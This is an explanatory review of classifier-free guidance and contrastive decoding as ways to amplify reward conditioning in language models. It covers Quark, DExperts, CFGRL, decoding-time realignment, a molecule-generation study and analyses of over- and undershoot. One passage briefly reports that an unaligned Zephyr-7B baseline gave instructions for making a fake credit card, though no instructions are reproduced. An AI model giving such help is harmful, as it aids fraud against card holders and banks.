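# Classifier-free guidance and contrastive decoding as amplifiers of reward conditioning in language models

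## Reward-conditioned language models and the scaling of logit differences

A reward-conditioned language model generates text from a prompt that contains the user's request and a label for how highly the output should score on some measure, such as politeness or the absence of toxic language. Its developers train it on texts labelled with their scores, and a user who wants a high-scoring text puts the high-score label in the prompt. The model may follow the label only loosely. Classifier-free guidance and contrastive decoding strengthen the label's effect during generation, with no further training. Both compare two predictions of the next word, one made with the desired condition and one without it, and exaggerate the difference.

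Ho and Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance for image generators in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), and it became routine in image generation. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes it as not widely adopted in language-model inference. Much of the direct evidence about guidance and reward therefore comes from work on molecule strings, images and robot actions.

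### Logits and reward tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so logits can be used in place of log-probabilities here. The program samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities.

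Reward conditioning changes this setup very little. Developers score a collection of outputs, sort the scores into bins, and put a token naming the bin in front of each output. Then they train the model on this text by ordinary next-token prediction. To predict well after the top bin's token, the model has to learn what distinguishes top-bin text from the rest. The training doesn't favour high reward, and the model learns to write bottom-bin text too. A preference for high reward comes only from the choice of token in the prompt.

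Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) is an early example of reward conditioning in language models. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-2 in a loop. In each round, the current model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and a scorer grades them. The program sorts the whole pool of graded texts by score and divides it into K equal parts, each with its own reward token. The model then trains on texts from all the parts, with a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2. For the next round, the model writes new texts when prompted with the highest-reward token. K was 5 for toxicity and sentiment, and 8 for repetition.

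Toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a Google service that rates comments. Ordinary GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts on 52% of the test prompts, compared with 3.5% for Quark with its best token. At any given point in training, toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best. Training on only the best part of the data reduced toxicity even further but made the text much less fluent and varied, which Lu and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

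Quark's reward tokens represent ranks in a pool of outputs. The pool improves during training, so the level each token represents shifts toward less toxic text. The commanded reward is therefore a position relative to other outputs, while the achieved reward is the score given to the finished text. The scorer, Perspective API, is itself a proxy, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit its biases.

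Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) moved the idea from fine-tuning to pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, and cut the number of bins to two. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, putting a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence (every line, for code) depending on whether its score cleared a threshold. They tried scores for toxicity, leaked personal information, and violations of a Python style guide. When prompted with the good token, the toxicity model produced samples with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinarily pretrained model.

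Neither group amplified anything. They put the token in the prompt and sampled from what came out.

### The guidance formula

Guidance needs two sets of logits at each step. The conditioned branch comes from the prompt with the reward token in it, and the unconditioned branch from the same prompt without the token. The user's request and the text so far stay in both. The program combines them as

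guided = unconditioned + γ × (conditioned − unconditioned)

and samples from the softmax of the result. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought this form into language modelling, with the whole prompt as the condition. The guidance scale γ is 0 for the unconditioned model and 1 for plain conditioning. Above 1 it extrapolates, past the conditioned prediction and away from the unconditioned one. The price is a second pass through the network for every token.

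Suppose a language model has written "The room was" in a hotel review, and only three continuations are possible. The reward is positivity, and the prompt asks for the top bin.

| Next token | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| fine | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| awful | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.025 |

The first two columns give the unconditioned and conditioned probabilities. Dividing the second by the first gives ratios of 2, 1 and 1/3. Adding γ times the logit difference multiplies each unconditioned probability by its ratio raised to the power γ, before normalization. At γ = 2, the three tokens therefore get 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.3 × 1/9 ≈ 0.033, and dividing these by their sum gives the last column. The probability of "fine" falls because "excellent" has grown, even though the reward token has no effect on "fine" at γ = 1.

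Guidance differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the conditioned branch's most likely tokens even more likely. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities in the conditioned column and rescales them, giving "fine" 0.60 and "excellent" 0.38, whereas guidance ranks "excellent" above "fine". Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance also lowers the average entropy of the next-token distribution (4.7 against 5.4), but it reorders the top tokens as well.

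### What Bayes' rule adds

The formula has a probabilistic reading, and the name "classifier-free" comes from it. Write x for a whole output and c for the reward label. An older method, classifier guidance, trains a separate classifier to estimate p(c|x), the probability that x carries the label, and aims to sample from

p(x) · p(c|x)^γ

suitably normalised. At γ = 1 this is ordinary conditioning. Larger values weight the classifier's verdict more heavily than the laws of probability would.

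Bayes' rule removes the need for the classifier. Since p(c|x) = p(x|c) · p(c) / p(x), and p(c) is the same for every x, the target is proportional to

p(x) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^γ

Taking logarithms gives log p(x) + γ(log p(x|c) − log p(x)), which is the guidance formula applied to whole texts. The ratio of the conditional to the unconditional probability takes the place of a classifier, so Ho and Salimans call it an implicit classifier. The hotel example has five equal bins, so the top bin has a prior probability of 0.2. Multiplying this prior by each word's ratio gives the implied probability that the finished review lands in the top bin: 0.40 after "excellent", 0.20 after "fine" and about 0.07 after "awful".

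The network's two branches are separate approximations, so their ratio may not correspond to a valid probability. If the prior is 0.2, the true ratio cannot exceed 5 for any text, because the implied probability would exceed 1. A network can still produce a ratio of 8, and γ then multiplies the error along with the signal.

The second gap is between whole texts and single tokens. The ideal distribution has one normalising constant for all texts, but the sampler normalises again at every step, by an amount that depends on what it has written so far, and these amounts don't cancel. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) work with a language model that writes molecules as strings. They explain that the per-token ratio tracks the chance of ending up with the label if the model takes this token now and continues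 *unguided*. They describe the guided sampler as an approximation to the ideal tilt. Their own version, which averages over many possible labels, makes a further approximation by replacing a logarithm of a sum with a sum of logarithms. They judge the fit to be better with a single yes-or-no label.

Most reward scorers are deterministic. A finished text either falls in the top bin or it doesn't, so the true p(c|x) is 1 or 0, and raising it to a positive power γ doesn't change it. In the ideal case, every γ above 0 therefore gives the same distribution, and plain conditioning already produces text in the commanded bin every time.

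Token-by-token sampling still depends on γ. Suppose a text can open with A or B, equally likely without the label, and that 30% of texts opening with A reach the top bin, against 10% of those opening with B. Proper conditioning opens with A 75% of the time, as does the ideal distribution at any positive γ. Token-by-token guidance at γ = 2 squares the odds and opens with A 90% of the time. If the continuations after A and B followed the conditional distribution exactly, every output would be in the top bin with or without the extra guidance, which would only reduce the share of outputs opening with B from 25% to 10%.

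So if a larger γ moves a real model's outputs into a different bin, it is because the trained branches are inexact. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, where they used guidance to improve policies on control tasks. With their binary label, the scale should in theory have had no effect, but they report that varying it improved performance.

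Weighting complete texts avoids the token-level gap but requires generating several candidates in full. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with models that can fill in a passage out of order. The method draws finished candidates, weights each by the ratio of its likelihoods with and without a set of example answers, raised to a power β, and resamples. The example answers serve as the condition, and the method uses no reward token.

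### Where the unconditioned branch comes from

Image models need deliberate training to predict without the condition. Developers blank out the condition in a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. *Intrinsic-Hybrid Latent Diffusion Models for Generative Modeling on Unknown Manifolds* (2026) gives the usual share as 10 to 20%, and Frans and colleagues used 10%. Peysakhovich and Berman did something similar in text, dropping randomly chosen properties from the description that precedes each molecule.

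Sanchez and colleagues apply classifier-free guidance without first training the model on examples with the condition dropped. A language model trains on windows of text that start anywhere, so it can already continue a passage whose beginning is missing. They therefore get the unconditioned branch by deleting the prefix. On their short-answer benchmarks, the unconditioned prompt started at the last token of the original prompt.

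Whether deleting the reward token works depends on how the model was trained, and neither historical example is well suited to it. Quark's training objective puts a reward token on every example, so a prompt without one is unfamiliar input. Korbak and colleagues left the token off a random 1% of sentences to keep the model competent on ordinary text, which amounts to the dropout that image developers use, but at a very low rate. A model that has rarely seen a prompt without a reward token may give a poor unconditioned branch, and γ scales any errors in it.

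*No Training, No Problem* (2024) shows, for image diffusion, that a prediction under an unrelated condition can replace a missing unconditional prediction. This probably works poorly for a model with five reward tokens, since each is a real command and none is irrelevant. One could instead average the predictions under all five, weighting each by the probability of its reward bin given the text so far, but this requires five forward passes per generated token. For diffusion language models, *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) computes the weaker prediction from a prompt corrupted with noise.

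### The same subtraction with other branches

Sanchez and colleagues also replace the empty prompt in the subtracted branch with a "negative prompt", which describes what the output should avoid. For a reward-conditioned model, its lowest reward token is an obvious choice, which makes the subtracted branch a low-reward branch. At γ = 1 this branch cancels, leaving plain conditioning. Above 1, in the Bayes reading, the power applies to the odds of a good label against a bad one instead of the probability of the good label alone.

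Subtracting the bottom-token branch also usually shifts the probabilities more than subtracting the neutral branch. If the bottom token in the hotel example gave "excellent", "fine" and "awful" probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, guidance at γ = 2 would raise "excellent" to 0.81, compared with 0.60 when the neutral branch was subtracted. Values of γ are therefore not comparable when different branches are subtracted.

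Contrastive decoding gets its two branches from two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large "expert" with a small "amateur" from the same family (OPT-13B with OPT-125M, for instance) and searched for text that maximises the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's. They reasoned that small models are more prone to repetition and incoherence, so subtracting the amateur's log-probability reduces these faults more than it reduces the text's good qualities. The method uses no reward label, and its condition, loosely speaking, is that the text comes from the larger model.

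The original contrastive decoding score is only the difference between the expert's and amateur's log-probabilities, with no multiplier and no starting branch. As γ grows without limit, the token ranking under guidance approaches the ranking by this score. This helps explain why Li and colleagues needed a plausibility mask to discard tokens that have low probability under the expert. They also describe a special case in which the expert and amateur are the same model, but the amateur sees only a shortened context. This is nearly the same as guidance, where the second branch omits the prompt.

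*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is older and closer to reward conditioning. It fine-tunes one GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), then steers a third, unmodified model by adding α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits) to its logits. Guidance usually adds the difference to the logits of the branch it subtracts, rather than to those of a separate base model. If the base model is also the expert, the DExperts formula reduces to (1 + α) × base − α × anti-expert, which is guidance with γ = 1 + α.

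Their toxicity figures give a first hint that adding a scaled logit difference has a larger effect than conditioning alone. Plain GPT-2 scored 0.527, and sampling from the non-toxic expert alone lowered the score only to 0.485. Adding the scaled difference between the large expert and anti-expert, with α = 2, lowered it to 0.314. However, the expert and anti-expert are separately trained models, not one model with two reward tokens.

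### Reading the scale in different papers

Papers define the weight in two incompatible ways. Some start from the unconditioned branch and multiply the whole difference between the branches by the weight, as in the formula above. Others start from the conditioned branch and add the difference multiplied by the weight. A weight of w in the second convention is equivalent to a weight of 1 + w in the first, because (1 + w) × conditioned − w × unconditioned equals unconditioned + (1 + w) × (conditioned − unconditioned).

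O'Brien and Lewis moved contrastive decoding to the second convention in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), giving it an adjustable weight β. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) presents the same form, while *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) keeps the first convention. The notation most likely to mislead readers is in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), which uses γ for the extra push.

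| Source | Weight as written | γ here |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | γ |
| *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* | γ | γ |
| Frans and colleagues | w | w |
| *Noise Your Prompt* | w | w |
| *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* | w | 1 + w |
| *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* | λ | 1 + λ |
| *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* | β | 1 + β |
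| *Detoxification for LLM* | β | 1 + β |
| Liu and colleagues, anti-expert only | α | 1 + α |
| *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* | γ | 1 + its γ |

A weight of 0 thus means no conditioning at all in the first four rows and ordinary conditioning in the rest.

### Achieved reward at a fixed command

Suppose the reward token stays fixed at the fourth of five bins while γ rises from 1 to 2 to 5. If the branches were exact, the outputs would stay in the fourth bin. Real branches are inexact, and the formula includes a term for how strongly a text suggests the label but none for the score itself. There is disagreement about how achieved reward would then change. Some hold that it might climb smoothly with γ, which would make the scale a usable control. Others hold that it might overshoot into the fifth bin, because the features that separate fourth-bin text from average text are mostly the features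 of high reward in general. Still others argue that the scale may be the wrong way to choose a level, since the reward token already specifies one.

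## The view that the guidance scale gives usable control of reward

On this view, a user can increase the reward of a trained model's outputs by raising γ, and the size of the increase depends on how far γ is raised. The main theoretical argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Frans and colleagues made this argument with CFGRL, a method that applies classifier-free guidance to simulated robots.

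### Guidance as policy improvement

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The advantage of an action is the expected total reward after the policy takes it, minus the policy's average total reward from the same situation, so an average action has an advantage of 0.

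CFGRL starts with a reference policy, usually one that imitates recorded behaviour, and reweights its actions:

new probability ∝ reference probability × f(advantage)

Frans and colleagues call the result a product policy. They prove that its expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's if f is bounded and non-negative and never decreases as the advantage rises. Within a single situation, such an f shifts probability towards better actions, so the average advantage is at least 0. If this holds in every situation, then by a textbook theorem the product policy's expected reward over the whole sequence is also at least as high as the reference policy's.

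Suppose three actions are equally likely and have advantages of −1, 0 and 1, and f gives them weights of 1, 2 and 4. Their new probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the average advantage rises from 0 to 0.43.

Frans and colleagues define a label, "optimal", whose probability for each action is proportional to f(advantage). By Bayes' rule, the ratio of an action's conditioned probability to its unconditioned probability is then also proportional to f, and guidance raises that ratio to the power γ. In the example, γ = 2 changes the weights to 1, 4 and 16 and raises the average advantage to 0.71, while γ = 4 raises it to 0.93. The maximum is 1, the advantage of the best available action.

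The theorem applies at every guidance scale γ ≥ 0, since f raised to the power γ still meets its conditions. But it only compares each guided policy with the reference policy. It doesn't show that γ = 4 beats γ = 2 over a long sequence, because the advantages are calculated as if the reference policy took over again after one action, while in practice the guidance continues.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *PrefPI* that expected utility never falls as the guidance scale γ grows, in an idealised case where guidance reweights complete sequences of actions. The rate at which expected utility changes with γ equals the covariance between the utility and the logarithm of the weight. These two quantities rise together, so their covariance can't be negative. The equivalent for text would be to reweight whole texts, which token-by-token guidance only approximates.

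The condition on f also limits which commands the theorem covers. The top reward bin fits the condition reasonably well, because a token that leads to better text generally makes that bin more likely. The fourth of five bins does not fit, because its probability rises as the text improves and then falls as the fifth bin becomes more likely, which would require f to decrease. The theorem therefore supports using γ to get more reward, but not to get a particular level below the top.

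### The scale as a weaker pull towards the reference

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually maximise

expected reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the model fluent and makes it less likely to exploit errors in the scorer. The policy that maximises this objective is also a product policy, with f equal to the exponential of advantage/β.

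If the weight at γ = 1 is the exponential of the advantage, then guidance at scale γ gives the exponential of γ × advantage, which yields the optimal policy for a penalty of β = 1/γ. Guidance lets a user try five values of γ on one trained model, whereas most training methods fix β in advance and need a separate run for each value.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for language models. It uses a model already aligned by reinforcement learning with penalty β and the original model from which that training started. If the aligned model is the exact optimum, multiplying the original model's probability for each text by the ratio (aligned/original) raised to the power γ gives exactly the model that training with penalty β/γ would have produced. Applying this token by token is an approximation, and it uses the guidance formula with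 the aligned model as the conditioned branch.

They tried it on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, with a request for help making a fake credit card. At γ = 0 the model gave instructions. At γ = 1 it advised against the idea and warned of the legal consequences. At γ = 10 it still warned the user but began to run words together. They also trained separate models at other penalties, and report that the guided models behaved very similarly to the retrained ones.

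That is good evidence from language models that scaling a logit difference can give control in known units. It doesn't transfer directly to a reward token. The ratio between an aligned model and its original encodes a numerical reward because of the training objective, whereas the ratio for a reward token encodes how probable the label is.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), a follow-up, avoids running two models by training a single model to reproduce their combined predictions at a value of γ that the developer picks beforehand. The developer cannot change γ in that model afterwards.

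*Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024), which trains fast image generators to copy slower, guided ones, identifies the reward that guidance maximises under ordinary conditioning. This reward is the log-ratio between the conditioned and unconditioned branches, summed over the noise levels of the diffusion process, and it measures the model's own evidence that the output fits the label. With the conditioned model as the reference, the guidance scale γ is 1 + 1/β, so γ = 2 corresponds to β = 1 and γ = 5 to β = 0.25. An outside scorer's reward rises only as far as the model's evidence tracks it.

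### Results from robot control

The main CFGRL experiment uses 24 simulated tasks in which a robot must cross a maze, move objects or solve a puzzle. The network is conditioned on a goal to reach, not a reward level. It learns to imitate recorded actions, given the current state and a state that the same recording reached later. The chance of reaching the goal after an action serves as f, so actions get graded weights instead of a yes-or-no label.

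Frans and colleagues compared γ = 1, which is ordinary goal-conditioned imitation, with γ = 3 on every task. They trained eight networks per task with different random seeds, or four when the robot's observations were only camera images. The table gives average success rates in percent for some of the tasks.

| Task | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| visual-cube-single | 1 | 13 | 37 |
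| visual-scene | 7 | 25 | 40 |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| pointmaze-teleport | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| visual-cube-double | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Raising γ from 1 to 3 increased the average on 17 of the 24 tasks, lowered it on three and left four unchanged. Many of the differences, including the drop on pointmaze-teleport, are smaller than the spread between seeds, but the large gains are well above it. This is a fair test of a fixed setting because it used the same value, γ = 3, on every task.

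When Frans and colleagues varied γ more widely, performance usually kept rising and sometimes dropped again. They write that stronger guidance gives stronger policies "up to a divergence point", and suspect that beyond it the policy moves too far from the training data. The theory assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, so it doesn't predict where that point lies, and a user has to find it by trial for each task. In separate experiments with a learned estimate of each action's value, the researchers picked the best of five scales between 1 and 3 for each task. Results picked this way show how much reward the scale can reach, but give little evidence about whether someone could have known the right setting beforehand.

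In one of their ablations, a single network that produced both branches worked better at large γ than two separate networks did, probably because the branches share learned features. This is encouraging for reward tokens, because a reward-conditioned language model also produces both branches from one network.

The experiments with learned values used a binary label, "at least average" or "below average". With this label, γ would be irrelevant if the branches were exact. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, object that the label discards information about how good an action is. They found that CFGRL usually did worse on 26 long tasks with rare rewards than their method, which conditions on the advantage as a number.

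Two related methods show a similar pattern. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) adds guidance to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The condition is the robot's current state, so γ exaggerates how much the action depends on that state. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole and the maximum score is 500, a partly trained policy's score rose from 338 at γ = 1 to 459 at γ = 20. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the score rose from 2,296 at γ = 1 to 3,509 at γ = 1.2, then fell to 2,254 at γ = 1.5. The confidence intervals are wide, but the usable range of γ is clearly much narrower on Walker2d, the harder task.

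PrefPI is closer to reward conditioning. In each round, a user picks the robot attempts they prefer, and the network trains on them with an extra marker in front of the written instruction, much like a reward token. Guidance at γ = 5 then exaggerates the marker's effect, and the next round starts from the result. On a real robot arm, three rounds and 150 labelled attempts raised the height at which it carried a cube from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm. In simulation, the more aggressive runs lost 20 to 30% in task success, and success on one task fell to roughly 30%. Since γ stayed at 5, the number of rounds determined how far the behaviour moved.

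### Guidance towards a reward function chosen later

Peysakhovich and Berman extended the argument to language models and to rewards not specified at training time. Their model learns to write an output x given a list of its properties y. A user then supplies a reward function r(y), which may trade off several properties, and their method, reward-weighted classifier-free guidance, steers generation towards a high r.

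The derivation starts from the Q-function. For a candidate next token, Q is the reward to expect if the model writes that token and then continues without guidance:

Q(token) = Σ r(y) · p(y | text so far, token)

with the sum running over all possible property lists y. The model doesn't output p(y | text so far, token), but Bayes' rule expresses it through quantities that the model does output:

Q(token) = Σ r(y) · p(y | text so far) · [p(token | y, text so far) / p(token | text so far)]

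Ordinary guidance uses the ratio in square brackets, with y as the condition. So Q is a weighted sum of guidance ratios, one for each property list, with more weight on lists that have a high reward. The ideal sampler multiplies each token's unconditioned probability by Q^γ, which means adding γ × log Q to its logit.

Peysakhovich and Berman replace the logarithm of a sum with a sum of logarithms, which lets them work with logit differences directly. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the replacement is never larger than the original. The size of the error varies between tokens. Suppose two property lists have equal weight. A token with ratios of 1 and 1 averages 1 either way. A token with ratios of 1.9 and 0.1 also averages 1, but averaging the logarithms gives it an effective ratio of 0.44. The approximation therefore undervalues tokens that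 suit some outcomes very well and others badly.

Summing over every possible y is infeasible, so the method draws a sample of property lists from real molecules and runs the network once for each. The sample doesn't take the text so far into account, because doing so would require many trial completions.

They also standardise the rewards, subtracting the sample's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives γ a unit that doesn't depend on how the user scaled r. Property lists with below-average reward then get negative weights, and the weights add up to zero. The unconditioned branch therefore cancels out of the guidance term, leaving a contrast between high-reward and low-reward lists. With a sample of two, the method reduces to the DExperts formula, with the better list as the expert and the worse one as the anti-expert. Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to negative weights,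 so the bound no longer covers the version they ran.

Finally, they allow only tokens in the 0.95 nucleus of the unconditioned branch, the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. This keeps guidance from selecting a very rare token whose ratio is huge only because its denominator is tiny. The restriction resembles the plausibility mask in contrastive decoding, except that it is computed from the unconditioned branch.

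### The molecule experiment

Peysakhovich and Berman trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on about 10 billion tokens of molecule strings in SMILES notation. The description before each string drew on 25 properties, such as molecular weight, number of rings and solubility in fat. More than 99% of the generated strings were valid molecules when the prompt described properties of a real one, and a single attempt matched over 95% of the requested properties on average.

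They tested 24 reward functions, each depending on one to four properties, which they selected from 50 proposed by Claude Opus because they looked reasonable. They normalised the results so that 0 is the unguided model's average reward and 1 is the reward of the best property list, y*, which they worked out by inspection. A molecule with exactly those properties may not exist. The baselines were reinforcement learning, run separately for each reward function, and direct conditioning, which just puts y* in the prompt.

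| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 2 sampled property lists | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Guidance, 8 lists | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance, 64 lists | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Direct conditioning on y* | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Guidance with 64 lists did about as well as 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning (mean 0.59). It needed no training for the particular reward and kept the molecules diverse. The mean for 2,000 steps is raised a lot by one reward function, for high molecular weight combined with drug-likeness, on which reinforcement learning scored 2.84. By the median, the lead of reinforcement learning at 2,000 steps over guidance is small.

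Direct conditioning beat guidance on 20 of the 24 functions. The four exceptions mostly reward a high value of one property and a low value of another when the two normally rise together. The training data contain few molecules like that, so naming the combination in the prompt works poorly. On a function that rewards drug-likeness without fat solubility, direct conditioning scored −0.14 and guidance scored 0.59. Guidance is useful here because it doesn't require knowing the best combination in advance.

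Most of the reward functions have at least one part that keeps rising the further a property moves in one direction. Three consist entirely of parts that peak at a target value. The fragment-like reward, for example, is highest at a molecular weight of 200 with two rings, and falls as either property moves above or below its target.

| Reward function | Direct conditioning | Guidance, 64 lists | Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps |
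|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment-like | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Kinase-like | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Soluble and permeable | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

These rows are the closest the experiment comes to requesting a middle level of reward, since an output can miss a requested level by being either too low or too high. Guidance moved the outputs towards the targets and did better than reinforcement learning on all three, but it moved them much less than a prompt that stated the targets explicitly.

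Peysakhovich and Berman tried guidance scales (γ) of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Reward increased somewhat between 1 and 2 and didn't change after that, so they used 2 for everything else. They present this as robustness, and it is for a user who wants as much reward as possible, because that user doesn't have to tune γ or, at least up to 8, avoid a point where the output diverges.

The plateau is a problem for the claim of control, because raising γ increases reward only up to some point at or below 2. With average reward at 0.56, a user who wants 0.8 can't get it by raising γ to 8. Reward may rise smoothly below 2, but two settings are too few to establish that. γ = 1 is also not plain conditioning in this method, because the weights are standardised. Reward varied more with the number of sampled property lists, rising from 0.16 with two lists to 0.56 with 64, but each extra list requires another pass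 through the network for every token.

The nucleus restriction probably explains part of the plateau. As γ grows, the sampler more often picks the permitted token with the strongest guidance, and once it picks that token almost every time, raising γ further has little effect. Without the restriction, reward might have kept rising, or it might have collapsed.

Peysakhovich and Berman also trained the unguided model to imitate its guided version. Doing this for 50 steps made later reinforcement learning converge much faster, but more imitation brought little further improvement and eventually made the model diverge. Alternating guidance with reinforcement learning was also unstable, which they attributed to the conditioned branch becoming outdated as the model's own molecules changed. So the gains from guidance don't simply add up when a developer applies it repeatedly.

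### When a larger scale corrects an undershoot

The case for control is clearest when the reward labels in the training data are noisy. Suppose the true rewards of a model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is the true reward plus random scorer error, also with variance 1. The prompt specifies a label of 1.

Plain conditioning undershoots. Average texts are more common than good ones, so many outputs labelled 1 are average texts with a lucky error, and the mean true reward among them is only 0.50. Guidance raises the probability of the label to the power γ:

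exp(−r²/2) × exp(−γ(1 − r)²/2)

The first factor is the distribution of true rewards r, and the second is the weight from guidance. Their product is another normal distribution, with mean γ/(1 + γ) and variance 1/(1 + γ).

| γ | Mean achieved reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Raising γ gives control in the ordinary sense, because it brings the mean closer to the command and narrows the spread around it, and the mean never passes 1. But the returns diminish quickly. A mean of 0.90 takes γ = 9, and 0.95 takes γ = 19. The mean also depends on how noisy the labels are. With noise of variance v it is γ/(γ + v), so a user needs to know v to tell which γ gives which reward. Without noise, the mean would be 1 at every positive γ.

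Zhou and Levine derived the general form of this weight for robot policies conditioned on a numerical advantage. They consider it a drawback that this kind of guidance penalises actions that are better than the commanded level as well as those that are worse, because they want the best action available. A user who wants a particular level of reward would find the same property useful.

The example fits human raters, or a language-model judge whose grades for the same text vary between runs, but not a scorer that always returns the same number. Zhou and Levine measured another source of undershoot. On 20 simulated tasks, policies trained in the usual way responded only weakly to the advantage in their input, and when conditioned on a high advantage, they often produced actions that fell short of it. Changing the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile altered the actions less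 than half as much as changing the random noise that starts sampling.

Guidance could in principle fix this too. If the network has learned the log-ratio between its branches at half the correct size for every token, γ = 2 restores the full ratio, and the guided model does what plain conditioning should have done. This works only if the shortfall is uniform. If the network has learned some features of high reward at full strength and others hardly at all, no single γ corrects both.

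Zhou and Levine chose to fix the training instead, mainly by making the conditioned branch learn only a correction to the unconditioned one. They also changed the guidance, adding γ times the difference between a high-label and a low-label branch to the unconditioned prediction. The terms that favour matching a particular label cancel, leaving a weight that rises steadily with the advantage. In the noisy-label example, contrasting a label of 1 with a label of −1 gives a mean reward of 2γ, so γ = 1 gives a reward of 2. The scale therefore sets the reward directly, without diminishing returns, and the formula doesn't cap the reward at 1.

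## The view that a larger scale overshoots the commanded reward

The missing cap matters to a user who asks for the fourth of five reward bins, but not to one who wants as much reward as possible. On this view, raising γ pushes the output past the reward level named in the prompt, both with ordinary guidance and with the high-minus-low version. The argument is mostly mathematical, with some support from image generators and a little from language models.

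### A conditioned branch that is too spread out

Suppose the rewards of unconditioned outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the prompt asks for a reward of 1. The network has learned the right average for this command but lacks precision, so the conditioned outputs centre on 1 with variance v. Guidance raises the unconditioned density to the power 1 − γ and the conditioned density to the power γ, and multiplies the two:

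exp(−(1 − γ)r²/2) × exp(−γ(r − 1)²/(2v))

The result is another normal distribution, with mean

γ / (γ(1 − v) + v)

and variance v / (γ(1 − v) + v). The table gives the mean.

| Variance v | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 | Limit as γ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | none |

Plain conditioning gives the correct mean in every row. When v = 1, the conditioned branch is the unconditioned one shifted up by 1, and guidance changes the shift to γ. When v is smaller, the mean levels off at 1/(1 − v) as γ grows, so the overshoot is bounded, but the limit can still be high, such as 10 when v is 0.9. When v is above 1, the formula breaks down once γ reaches v/(v − 1), because the product no longer has a finite integral.

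The same factor applies to any command. At v = 0.5 and γ = 2, a command of 2 gives an average reward of 2.67, and a command of −1 gives −1.33. A command of 0, the unconditioned average, gives 0 at every γ, because guidance amplifies the differences between commanded and unconditioned outputs, and here their average rewards are the same. Only the spread of rewards changes.

In the noisy-label example of the previous section, the conditioned branch also had a variance of 0.5, but the guided mean never passed the command because the branch was centred on 0.50, which correctly allowed for lucky scoring errors. Dividing by the unconditioned density removes that allowance, so the weight that guidance amplifies peaks at exactly 1. An underfitted branch centred on 1 has no such allowance to remove, but the division still shifts the peak upward, to 2.

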